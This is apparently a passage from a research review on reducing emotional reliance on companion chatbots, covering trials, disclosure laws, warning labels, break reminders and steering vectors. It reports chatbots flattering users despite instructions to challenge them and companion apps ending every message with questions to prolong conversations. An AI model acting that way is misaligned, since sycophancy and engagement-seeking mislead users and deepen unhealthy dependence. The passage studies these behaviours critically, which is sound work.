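A chatbot can also ask the reflective questions itself. Unlike a form, it can follow up on a vague answer, and it is already open when Anna wants to talk about her sister. But to answer its questions she has to confide in it, which can deepen her attachment. Each answer also gives the chatbot something new to ask about. A good question might help her see the quarrel differently but also make her more likely to bring the next quarrel to the chatbot.

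Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this in the conversations they collected from users of companion chatbots. People expressed dependence after telling the chatbot about their problems and feelings and receiving support. One user, who seemed to have nobody else to talk to, told the chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". The transcripts can't show that confiding caused the dependence, since people with nobody else to talk to are likely to both confide in a chatbot and depend on it.

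### One session after a break-up

The most encouraging trial involved people who had been through a romantic break-up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to either one session with a chatbot called overit or a comparison group that only filled in questionnaires.

A session usually lasted about 20 minutes. Overit first asked what had happened and looked for a belief behind the distress, such as "I'm not good enough". It then went through the evidence for and against that belief, and asked "what if" questions to help the user understand the break-up differently. At the end, it asked what now seemed different and gave a clear closing message.

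Because of sycophancy, a model told both to comfort people and to challenge their beliefs often just comforts them. To prevent this, Menzel and colleagues gave the model instructions for only one stage at a time. They also sent the model a separate request to check, for example, whether the user had considered another interpretation. Overit had to identify a harmful belief before moving on to alternatives, and sessions could last at most 18 turns.

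| Average fall in break-up distress | Overit | Questionnaires only | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.70 |
| After about 36 days | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.26 |

The effect after a week is several times larger than the average effect of private writing on depression, but the comparison favors overit because its control group had no exercise to do, unlike those in the writing trials. The benefit could therefore have come from thinking about the break-up for 20 minutes, telling the story, or expecting to feel better. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't separate these from the effect of challenging beliefs.

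The effect size of 0.70 also depends on how it was calculated. It is the difference between the groups divided by the spread in how much people changed, which was about 8 points. Dividing instead by the spread in people's distress scores at the start, which was about 11 points, gives an effect size of about 0.5.

Other features of the trial could have inflated the result. Only the participants who used overit saw their distress presented as a "recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. About a third of participants did not complete the seven-day questionnaire. If people who were disappointed with overit were more likely to drop out, the benefit would look larger than it was.

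By the later follow-up, the comparison group had made up much of the difference. Menzel and colleagues suggest that overit may have sped up recovery without changing how well people eventually recovered. Faster recovery could still matter to someone who is miserable, but the average participant's relationship had ended almost 18 months earlier, and nearly a third of participants already had a new partner.

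The trial measured distress about a former partner, not reliance on a chatbot, so it can't show whether people wanted to return to overit the next time they felt low. Participants found overit empathic and trustworthy, and in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more also reported more emotional dependence on it. A single session with a planned ending leaves little time for a habit to form. Menzel and colleagues propose testing repeated sessions, which might help more but would also give people more opportunity to become attached.

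### The same questions on a form

A fairer test of what the chatbot adds would give the comparison group the same questions without a chatbot. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed the conversations from a randomised trial that used this design. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, planning how to reach it and imagining their future. Some did this with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions on a form. The trial had two parts, one with 165 students and the other with 277 people recruited online.

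Daily surveys suggested that both formats helped. In the larger study, however, people who had used the chatbot were slightly less committed to their career plans than those who had used the form, slightly more doubtful about them, and had a weaker sense of purpose in life. They were also more open to changing direction, which could help someone with a poor plan. The differences were small, but they give no reason to prefer the chatbot, especially since a form costs almost nothing to run. People in both groups wrote about 1,400 words, so the chatbot did not lead people to write more.

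The chatbot had instructions not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages and challenged them in about 1%. More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged. Nepal and colleagues found no link between this flattery and any outcome, but the result shows that telling a chatbot to challenge its users isn't enough to make it do so. The separate checks in overit were meant to solve this problem.

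Doubt about career plans was linked instead to pressure to decide. The form asked for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when someone hesitated. The people it pressed most often ended up the most doubtful. This may be partly because people who were already unsure hesitated more, so they were asked again more often. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for people's scores before the trial, but that would not account for doubts that arose during it.

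They also suggest that people experience the same question differently when it comes from a chatbot. Nothing happens if someone skips a question on a form, but a chatbot seems to be waiting for a reply, and not answering can feel like ignoring a person. Anna may feel this more strongly with a companion she has known for months. If it asks at one in the morning how she is feeling, she may stay to answer out of politeness.

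### Answering as somebody else

Perspective-taking reminders worked fairly well for student drinkers, and a chatbot could use a similar technique. In *Alter egos alter engagement* (2025), researchers had 96 students talk about mental well-being with an animated chatbot. It asked nine open questions about things like what troubled them, how they had coped before and what they might do next. Half answered as themselves, while the others chose a friend, relative or someone else they knew who might benefit from the conversation, described that person's character and worries, and then answered as that person.

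The typical answer from students who spoke as someone else was about 20 words long, compared with 10 for students who spoke as themselves. Their answers also revealed more about the speaker's thoughts, but not more about feelings. These results cover only 55 students because a technical fault lost the other conversations.

Both groups became more ready to do something about their own well-being, but speaking as someone else produced no greater improvement. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so the students might have reported more readiness only because they had been answering questions about well-being.

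Here the longer answers brought no extra change, and a companion user who gave them might have become more attached to the chatbot. That is a reason not to judge a reflective chatbot's effect on emotional reliance by how much people tell it, even though companies can easily count words and longer answers may look like deeper reflection.

However, students who had spoken as someone else were more sceptical of the exercise and less willing to use a chatbot for their well-being than those who had spoken as themselves. The researchers treated this as a drawback because they wanted students to accept such chatbots, but a little scepticism might help someone who already relies on one too much.

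The study did not quite test self-distancing. If Anna answered as her friend Maria, she would mostly discuss Maria's problems instead of her own quarrel. She might learn something from this, but she could also avoid thinking about her sister altogether. She would also give a company private information about Maria without Maria's consent.

### A month of personal conversations

The largest experiment on this subject found that regular personal conversations with a chatbot did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and ate dinner alone more often.

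*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment involved 12,365 people. Those in the conversation group also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group rated theirs. Enjoying a chat is therefore a poor guide to whether the habit is good for the user.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan the researchers wrote before the experiment began, suggested that daily conversations might give people a structure for reflecting on their feelings, and so make them happier and more sociable. Alternatively, the conversations might encourage rumination or replace time with other people. The results fit the second set of predictions, but they don't establish why people became lonelier, since rumination and less time with friends can each lead to the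 other.

The harm may also have been small for most people. The plan was for about 8,000 people to complete the experiment, enough to detect effect sizes as low as 0.06, less than a third of what researchers conventionally call small. With so many participants, a result can be reliable even if few people would notice a change in their lives.

The experiment tested ordinary personal conversations, not a designed exercise in reflection. Participants chose their own AI tool and talked about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns, without instructions like those in overit to challenge a particular belief and then stop. They also talked because a researcher asked them to, whereas Anna opens her companion because she wants to. If someone doesn't want to discuss her worries with a chatbot, being asked to do so every day might only make her dwell on them.

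It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the chatbot. The comparison group had no daily exercise, so thinking about personal problems every day might have made people lonelier even without AI. Researchers could test this by asking a third group to write about the same subjects in a private diary.

Other research has found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In one study from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), talking to an AI companion helped about as much as interacting with another person. Another study followed users for a week and also found that they felt less lonely after chatting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the French result, because if a chat at midnight makes Anna feel less lonely, she might make less effort to see Maria at the weekend.

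### Whom people would rather talk to

A month of conversations with a chatbot may also change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. At the start and end of the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

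| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Whatever the participant liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible change | Negligible change |

Shi and colleagues think people often find emotional support from AI by accident. Someone might ask for help with an apology, mention how guilty she feels, and get a kinder reply than she expected. The next time she feels guilty, she may go straight to the chatbot. The shift among people who could talk about anything fits this account, since the researchers had not asked them to discuss their feelings.

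In the same trial, the assigned topic had no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. The trial measured preferred support with a separate question, so the two results are compatible. A person can become more willing to confide in an AI without yet seeing her friends less or feeling distressed when she can't chat. The preference might be an early step towards emotional reliance, or people might just have found out what ChatGPT could do.

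The evidence for the shift is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Shi and colleagues report how much each group changed, but not a test of whether the groups changed by different amounts. The contrast with non-personal conversations makes the passage of time a less likely explanation for the shift, but without that test it is hard to know how much chance contributed. The shift is also in stated preferences, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not match whom participants actually turn to.

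The French experiment found more loneliness, whereas the MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between topics. One likely reason is that the French comparison group carried on as usual, while everyone in the other trial had a chatbot. Comparing topics would therefore miss any harm that daily chatting does regardless of topic.

The French experiment was also about twelve times as large as the MIT and OpenAI trial. If the trial's 981 participants were split evenly among the topics, each topic had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect an effect size of roughly 0.2 but not 0.1. A small harm could therefore have occurred in both experiments but shown up only in the French one.

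### Questions that end a conversation or prolong it

Some AI companions use questions to keep people talking, unlike Overit, which used them to guide people towards an ending. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that ended every message with a question. One recalled, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me".

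Another participant told his companion that he felt down. It encouraged him to describe his feelings, and he said that doing so made him feel better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked whether he now felt warmth or relief, and added that it had all the time in the world for him. Describing his feelings may have helped him reflect, but the follow-up question mainly gave him a reason to keep talking.

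A companion chatbot could give users a reason to return even as they said goodbye. When one student left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear about his day that evening. A friend might say the same thing out of interest, and some users surely like it. But unlike a friend, who needs to sleep, a companion app can send another question at any hour.

The interviews show that companions do this, but not how common it is or whether it makes people chat for longer. Chen and Hiniker recruited mainly through online communities and contacted some people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the participants may have had unusually intense experiences. Some participants used general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so this behavior may not be limited to apps marketed as companions.

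Suppose Anna has spent ten minutes telling her companion about the quarrel. The companion could close the conversation by asking, "What is one thing you'd like to say to your sister tomorrow?" After she answered, it would tell her that this sounds like a good place to stop and wish her good night. Or it could prolong the conversation by asking, "That must have hurt so much. What else has she done to make you feel this way?" Her answer would give them another old grievance to discuss.

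Both questions sound caring and ask her to reflect, but only the first leads to something she can do without the chatbot. She can answer the second only by chatting more. Even the question about tomorrow would prolong the conversation if the chatbot followed it with "And how do you think she'll react?" A designer therefore needs to decide what the chatbot does after the user answers, as well as what it asks.

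It is easier to check whether a chatbot stops after one closing question than whether it is suitably warm. A company could count how many more messages people send after a supposedly final question, and how often the chatbot replies with another question. Nepal and colleagues found that their chatbot mostly followed rules that anyone could check in the text, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but ignored instructions about its manner. So a chatbot would probably follow a rule to stop after one closing question more reliably than an instruction to avoid encouraging dependence.

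A closing question can also do harm if the chatbot insists on an answer. If Anna doesn't know what she wants to say to her sister, asking her again would be the kind of pressure that was associated with greater doubt in the career study. It would be better for the chatbot to accept that she hasn't decided and end the conversation anyway. But if someone is in danger, the chatbot shouldn't end the conversation until they have help from a person.

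The difference in endings might help explain why overit seemed to help while the French conversations did harm, but this is a guess, because the two studies also differed in length, subject, participants and measures. Researchers could test the explanation by giving two groups the same reflective chatbot and having it end the session for only one of them.

### The missing trial

No trial appears to have tested whether reflection prompts reduce emotional reliance on a chatbot. Researchers have measured how chatbot-led reflection affects distress, doubt and readiness to change, and how personal conversations with chatbots affect loneliness.

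Such a trial would need at least three groups of regular companion users. One group would use their companions as usual. Before each chat, the second would answer a short question on a separate screen, such as "Who else could you talk to about this?" The third would get the same question from the companion itself. If the separate screen reduced reliance but the companion's question did not, the conversation around the question would probably explain the difference.

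The trial would also have to be fairly large. To have a good chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each to finish. If a third dropped out, as in the break-up trial, they would have to recruit nearly 600 for each group. They would also need to record use of other chatbots, in case participants switched to those.

Without this evidence, a separate screen looks like the safer choice for people who already rely heavily on a companion. It worked about as well as a chatbot for career plans, and it doesn't give them another message to answer.

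## Disclosure notices, warning labels and break reminders

Most messages that chatbot users now see are simpler than a reflective question on a separate screen. A disclosure notice tells users that the chatbot is an AI. A warning label describes how the chatbot tends to behave, for example that it may agree with people too readily. A break reminder suggests stopping for a while. New York and California require some of these messages, and OpenAI has added break reminders to ChatGPT. Most of these messages give people a fact or a suggestion without asking them to examine anything, so they could fail to reduce unhealthy reliance even if reflection works.

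### What New York and California require

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of any age. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service bots and systems that companies mainly design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

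The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell chatbot users that they are not communicating with a human. Users must be told at the start of an interaction, but not more than once a day if they start several. If an interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer-service bots and simple voice assistants. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a general assistant like ChatGPT might fall under California's law but outside New York's.

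| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Notice at the start and every three hours | Notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
| Minors | Same as adults | If the company knows the user is a minor, a notice that the chatbot is AI, then a reminder every three hours |
| Break reminder | None | Part of the three-hour reminder for minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

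The New York penalties come from the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), which sends the money to a suicide prevention fund.

In New York, a man who uses a role-play app from eleven at night until three in the morning would see a notice at eleven and another at about two. In California, he might see nothing, because he is an adult and knows that he is talking to an AI. If he were 16 and the company knew it, a message at two would tell him that the chatbot was not human and suggest a break, but he would already have been using the app for three hours.

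Fewer than 2% of teenage ChatGPT users chat for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Those few may well include the teenagers who most need a reminder, and sessions on companion apps could be longer. But someone like Anna, who talks to her companion for 40 minutes most evenings, could become very dependent on it without ever chatting for three hours straight.

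An earlier version of California's bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, required notices for all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law has neither provision.

The law also will not produce much evidence about whether its reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to those subjects, so they will not show whether teenagers took breaks.

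New York's governor presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. However, the law only requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice. It does not require the chat to pause or the user to confirm that they want to continue, so a line of text above the conversation might be enough. In the one sec experiment, the pause worked but the message did not.

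Other governments have written similar rules. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. China's internet regulator published a stricter draft in December 2025. It called for a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use, and further notices for users who showed signs of dependence.

### Four banners above a flattering chatbot

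*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain notice and two stronger warnings. The researchers recruited people online who had been through certain kinds of dispute, such as one over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant sent eight messages about their dispute to a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and not to suggest apologising, or anything else, unless the user asked about it.

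The 2,610 people in the analysis all talked to this same flattering chatbot. What differed was the banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- **No label:** The chat had no banner.
- **Plain notice:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy warning:** The banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Sycophancy and harm warning:** A further sentence told people that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

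Afterwards, people rated the chatbot and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows effect sizes compared with no label.

| Outcome | Plain notice | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
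| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
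| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain notice, the closest to what New York requires, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. This is not surprising, since people who sign up to chat with an AI presumably know it is one.

The stronger warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot. With an effect size of 0.15, about 56% of the people who saw no label would be more eager to return than the average person who saw the warning, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Some of the results were barely statistically significant.

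The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a label had failed to reduce the chatbot's influence only if the data ruled out a benefit of that size. Neither of the stronger warnings met this standard for people's belief that they were right, because the data were compatible with reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to make amends, the longer warning met it comfortably and the shorter one narrowly missed.

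The estimated drop in how right people felt (0.08 and 0.09) is also not far below the drop in their intention to return (0.15 and 0.11). Only one pair of results is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the warnings affected the two outcomes differently. A safer conclusion is that the warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and reduced its influence very little, if at all.

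Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a chatbot might still influence people after a warning. People may consider the warning when they stop to judge the chatbot, but still be influenced by its flattery because it makes them feel understood, a feeling that no label changed. They cite earlier research in which flattery from other people kept affecting recipients' behaviour even after they recognised it as insincere. People may also think a general warning applies to somebody else. Anna could agree that chatbots flatter people and still believe that hers is right about her sister. Or a label may make people feel that they now understand how the system works, and so rely on it more confidently.

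A more personal warning might work better if the problem is that the current one seems to be about other people. For example, Anna could see a message that the chatbot had taken her side in all of its last eight replies. Personal feedback reduced requests for full answers in the fractions experiment, but nobody in the label experiment saw a personal warning.

The experiment also had no group that talked to a more balanced chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a label could have removed. Each person had only one short conversation. A label might start to have an effect after weeks of use, or people might stop noticing it within days.

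### Going back less often

A warning could reduce a chatbot's harm by getting people to use it less, even if the chatbot stays just as persuasive. For compulsive use and emotional reliance, how often someone returns is nearly the whole problem. Suppose Anna asks her chatbot about her sister on 20 evenings a month, and a warning cuts that to 16. Each conversation would still leave her just as sure she was right, but on the other four evenings she might ask Maria, who has met the sister and might disagree.

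But the researchers measured only what people intended to do, and did not check whether anyone used a chatbot less the following week. Participants answered one question on a seven-point scale, just after a conversation in which the warning stayed on screen throughout. Those who had just read that the chatbot flatters people could easily tell which answer would sound sensible. Many of the Reddit users who described themselves as addicted had stronger intentions than these participants but still reinstalled the app.

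The participants also had little to give up. They had known this chatbot for only eight messages, and were asked whether they would use it again for similar problems. Anna goes back to her companion largely because she feels understood, and the warnings did not change how understood people felt. I therefore expect a label to put off someone looking for sound advice more than someone looking for comfort.

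Lower trust in a chatbot can even be a risk if the chatbot's influence stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings may give people a false sense of protection. Anna might read the banner, think "I know it flatters me", and feel she has allowed for it, while remaining just as convinced that her sister should apologise first.

### Can "not human" notices backfire?

The best argument for the notices applies even to users who know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, accepts that people know this but points out that they start to treat the AI like a person and react to it emotionally. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), he argues that a reminder "interrupts that process" before a user becomes attached. On this view, the notice reminds users of a fact they know but have stopped thinking about.

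Disclosure laws have other advantages. Some users, such as young children or people who are confused or unwell, may not know they are talking to a chatbot, and they are entitled to the truth. A notice also costs a company almost nothing, and the laws give the attorney general or an injured user a specific duty to enforce.

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think the notices could make things worse. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, draws on studies of people who already have relationships with chatbots. They did not run an experiment on reminders.

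They begin with the finding that these people know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. They then argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or tell everyone at school. People tend to feel closer to someone they confide in, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might encourage more confiding, and so more attachment.

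They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users feel both comforted by a companion and sad that it isn't real, and a reminder could bring back the sadness at a bad moment. For someone with nobody else to turn to, Laestadius says, it "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They would keep reminders, but want research into how to word them, when to send them and when to hold them back. They expect the risk to be lower in less emotional conversations.

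There is good evidence that people can know an AI companion is artificial and still feel guilt, obligation, grief or distress. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found this by analysing 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the study can't show how common these feelings are.

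The claim that reminders increase confiding is much more speculative. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, a notice gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. It could only increase confiding by making them more aware of that fact. Bores's argument also depends on this greater awareness, but he expects it to weaken attachment, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that it could strengthen attachment.

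The label experiment gives a little evidence against both predictions. The plain notice stayed on the screen for the whole conversation, and people felt no more or less understood than without it. But the researchers did not measure how much people confided or whether the notice upset them. The participants also had no existing bond with the chatbot, so the experiment did not test the people most likely to be distressed, who are isolated and have had a companion chatbot for many months.

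The exact wording could matter too. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as also telling users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The law's section on notices requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The difference is important for someone like Anna, who has always known that her companion is software but could be hurt much more by a message telling her that it has never felt anything for her.

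### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example pop-up with a message that the user has been chatting for a while, the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users had to select "Keep chatting" to continue, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, and OpenAI did not announce how often the reminder would appear.

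This pop-up at least stops the conversation for a moment, which the New York notice doesn't have to do. But neither button is labelled as a way to leave. An option to back out was the most effective part of the one sec app, so OpenAI could easily test a button marked "Finish for today".

OpenAI has since made the reminders more frequent for teenagers, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders and cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as an AI. A reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

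If reminders depend on total use within a period, people who chat in bursts get them too. Suppose a teenager chats for 30 minutes, stops for 20, and repeats this all evening. She would reach 90 minutes of use after two hours and ten minutes and see a reminder. If the rule counted only unbroken use, she might never see one.

Teenagers and parents can also set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. This is the strongest kind of friction, because it doesn't rely on the user deciding to stop chatting at midnight. A determined teenager could still open another chatbot, though.

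Other companies have similar features. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a dashboard called Reflect with break reminders (Bonifacic, 2026, *How To Use Claude's Reflect Dashboard*).

### What the published figure measures

In its first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, according to Geo News. That seems high compared with the phone experiments, in which people turned back at about a third of prompts at best.

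However, the figure doesn't measure the reminder's effect, because there was no comparison group. People who have been chatting for 90 minutes may be about to stop anyway. Suppose that, without a reminder, these chats would last another 20 minutes on average and be equally likely to end at any moment. About 22% would then end within five minutes, so the reminder would account for a little over half of the breaks. If the chats would last only another seven minutes on average, about half would end within five minutes anyway, and the reminder would have had no effect.

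What counts as a break is also unclear. A teenager who ends one chat may start another about something else, or come back ten minutes later. Total daily use, which TikTok measured for its own prompt, would be more informative. OpenAI could test whether the reminder reduces use by withholding it from a random group of users for a month and comparing how long both groups spent on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives detailed figures for how changes to the model affected its replies to emotionally reliant users, but none for the break reminders it also mentions.

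OpenAI's goals might also give it a reason to prefer break reminders to warning labels. The company says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but that it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder that shortens a session but leaves people just as likely to return fits both aims, while a sycophancy warning that makes them less inclined to return conflicts with the second.

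Outside tests of other protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT give reason to check break reminders independently too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day as OpenAI's figures, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and warned that the new version could give parents false confidence. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, which received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The testers said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The dispute is about alerts, not break reminders, but it shows that whether a protection works can depend on details that a company's announcement leaves out.

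### Telling people something and asking them something

A disclosure notice doesn't require the reader to do anything. Anna can read the words "not human", agree with them and keep typing. A sycophancy warning comes closer to prompting reflection because it suggests she may be wrong, but she still has to ask herself whether she is. ChatGPT's break reminder is worded as a question, but she can answer it with one tap, without considering how she feels or why she is still chatting.

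A reflection prompt would leave more of the thinking to her. Before the chatbot gave its opinion of the quarrel, a box could ask, "How would your sister describe what happened?" To answer, she would have to recall the quarrel, including the remark she left out when she told the chatbot about it. She would then have another account in mind when the chatbot told her that she had done nothing wrong.

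The label experiment is weak evidence against reflection prompts, because none of its banners asked people to do anything. Researchers could adapt its design to test such a prompt by keeping the flattering chatbot and the same measures, and adding a group that answers the question about the other person before the conversation starts. They would need about 700 recruits in each group, as Ibrahim and colleagues had, to detect an effect size of 0.15.

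Researchers should also include a group that answers an unrelated question of the same length, such as what the room looked like, to account for the effect of the delay. If people became more willing to apologise only when asked the question about the other person, it would be the first good sign that a prompt can reduce a chatbot's influence on how someone sees a quarrel, which the warnings did not reliably do.

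## Changing how the model behaves

Reflection prompts, labels and reminders are meant to change how users respond to a chatbot, without changing the chatbot itself. A developer can instead change how the chatbot behaves, for example by training it to claim fewer feelings or to agree less readily. Users then don't have to notice a message or keep up an exercise, and the change reaches people who would never switch on an optional prompt. How much this helps depends on how much the chatbot's manner contributes to reliance, and on what users lose when a company changes it.

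### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The most direct evidence comes from a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly a model showed relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond by, for example, claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself or appearing personally invested in the user.

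They did this with a steering vector. While a language model writes a reply, it represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers go with a particular trait, such as friendliness. A steering vector is one of these patterns. Researchers can add it to the model's numbers to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or add half of it for a milder effect. This gives finer control than a written instruction to "be friendly", and users can't easily override it with their messages.

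Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings researchers can access. The versions ranged from −1, the coldest and most formal, through 0, the model's normal behaviour, to +1, the most relationship-seeking. If Anna told them about the quarrel with her sister, the −1 version might list ways to settle a dispute, while the +1 version might reply that it had been worrying about her and had once felt the same. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the versions differed as intended and that their replies still made sense.

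The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version of the model each. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and whether the model could remember their earlier chats, though memory made little difference to most outcomes.

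The main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. People who used a relationship-seeking version (+0.5 or +1) scored 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). The table shows the other main differences, also out of 100, alongside the effect of the topic.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with political topics |
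|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance here covers participants following the AI's advice, using what it had told them, and wanting to bring it a problem before the next session, so it includes some healthy use. The model's manner had a small effect on reliance that was only just statistically significant. These comparisons are also between versions on opposite sides of the model's normal behaviour, so a company that made its chatbot slightly cooler might see smaller changes.

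Even so, the trial found an effect on attachment. The earlier MIT and OpenAI trial, which varied only the chatbot's voice and the topic, found none.

### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people had slowly tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more.

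By contrast, sadness about the conversations ending grew over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and people can be sorry to lose something even when they have grown a little bored with it.

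Kirk and colleagues found that in 23% of participants, sadness about endings rose over the month while liking for the chatbot fell. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more person in every 23 (about 4%) to show this pattern. But people can show it without finding it hard to stop using the chatbot, so these figures don't measure compulsive use.

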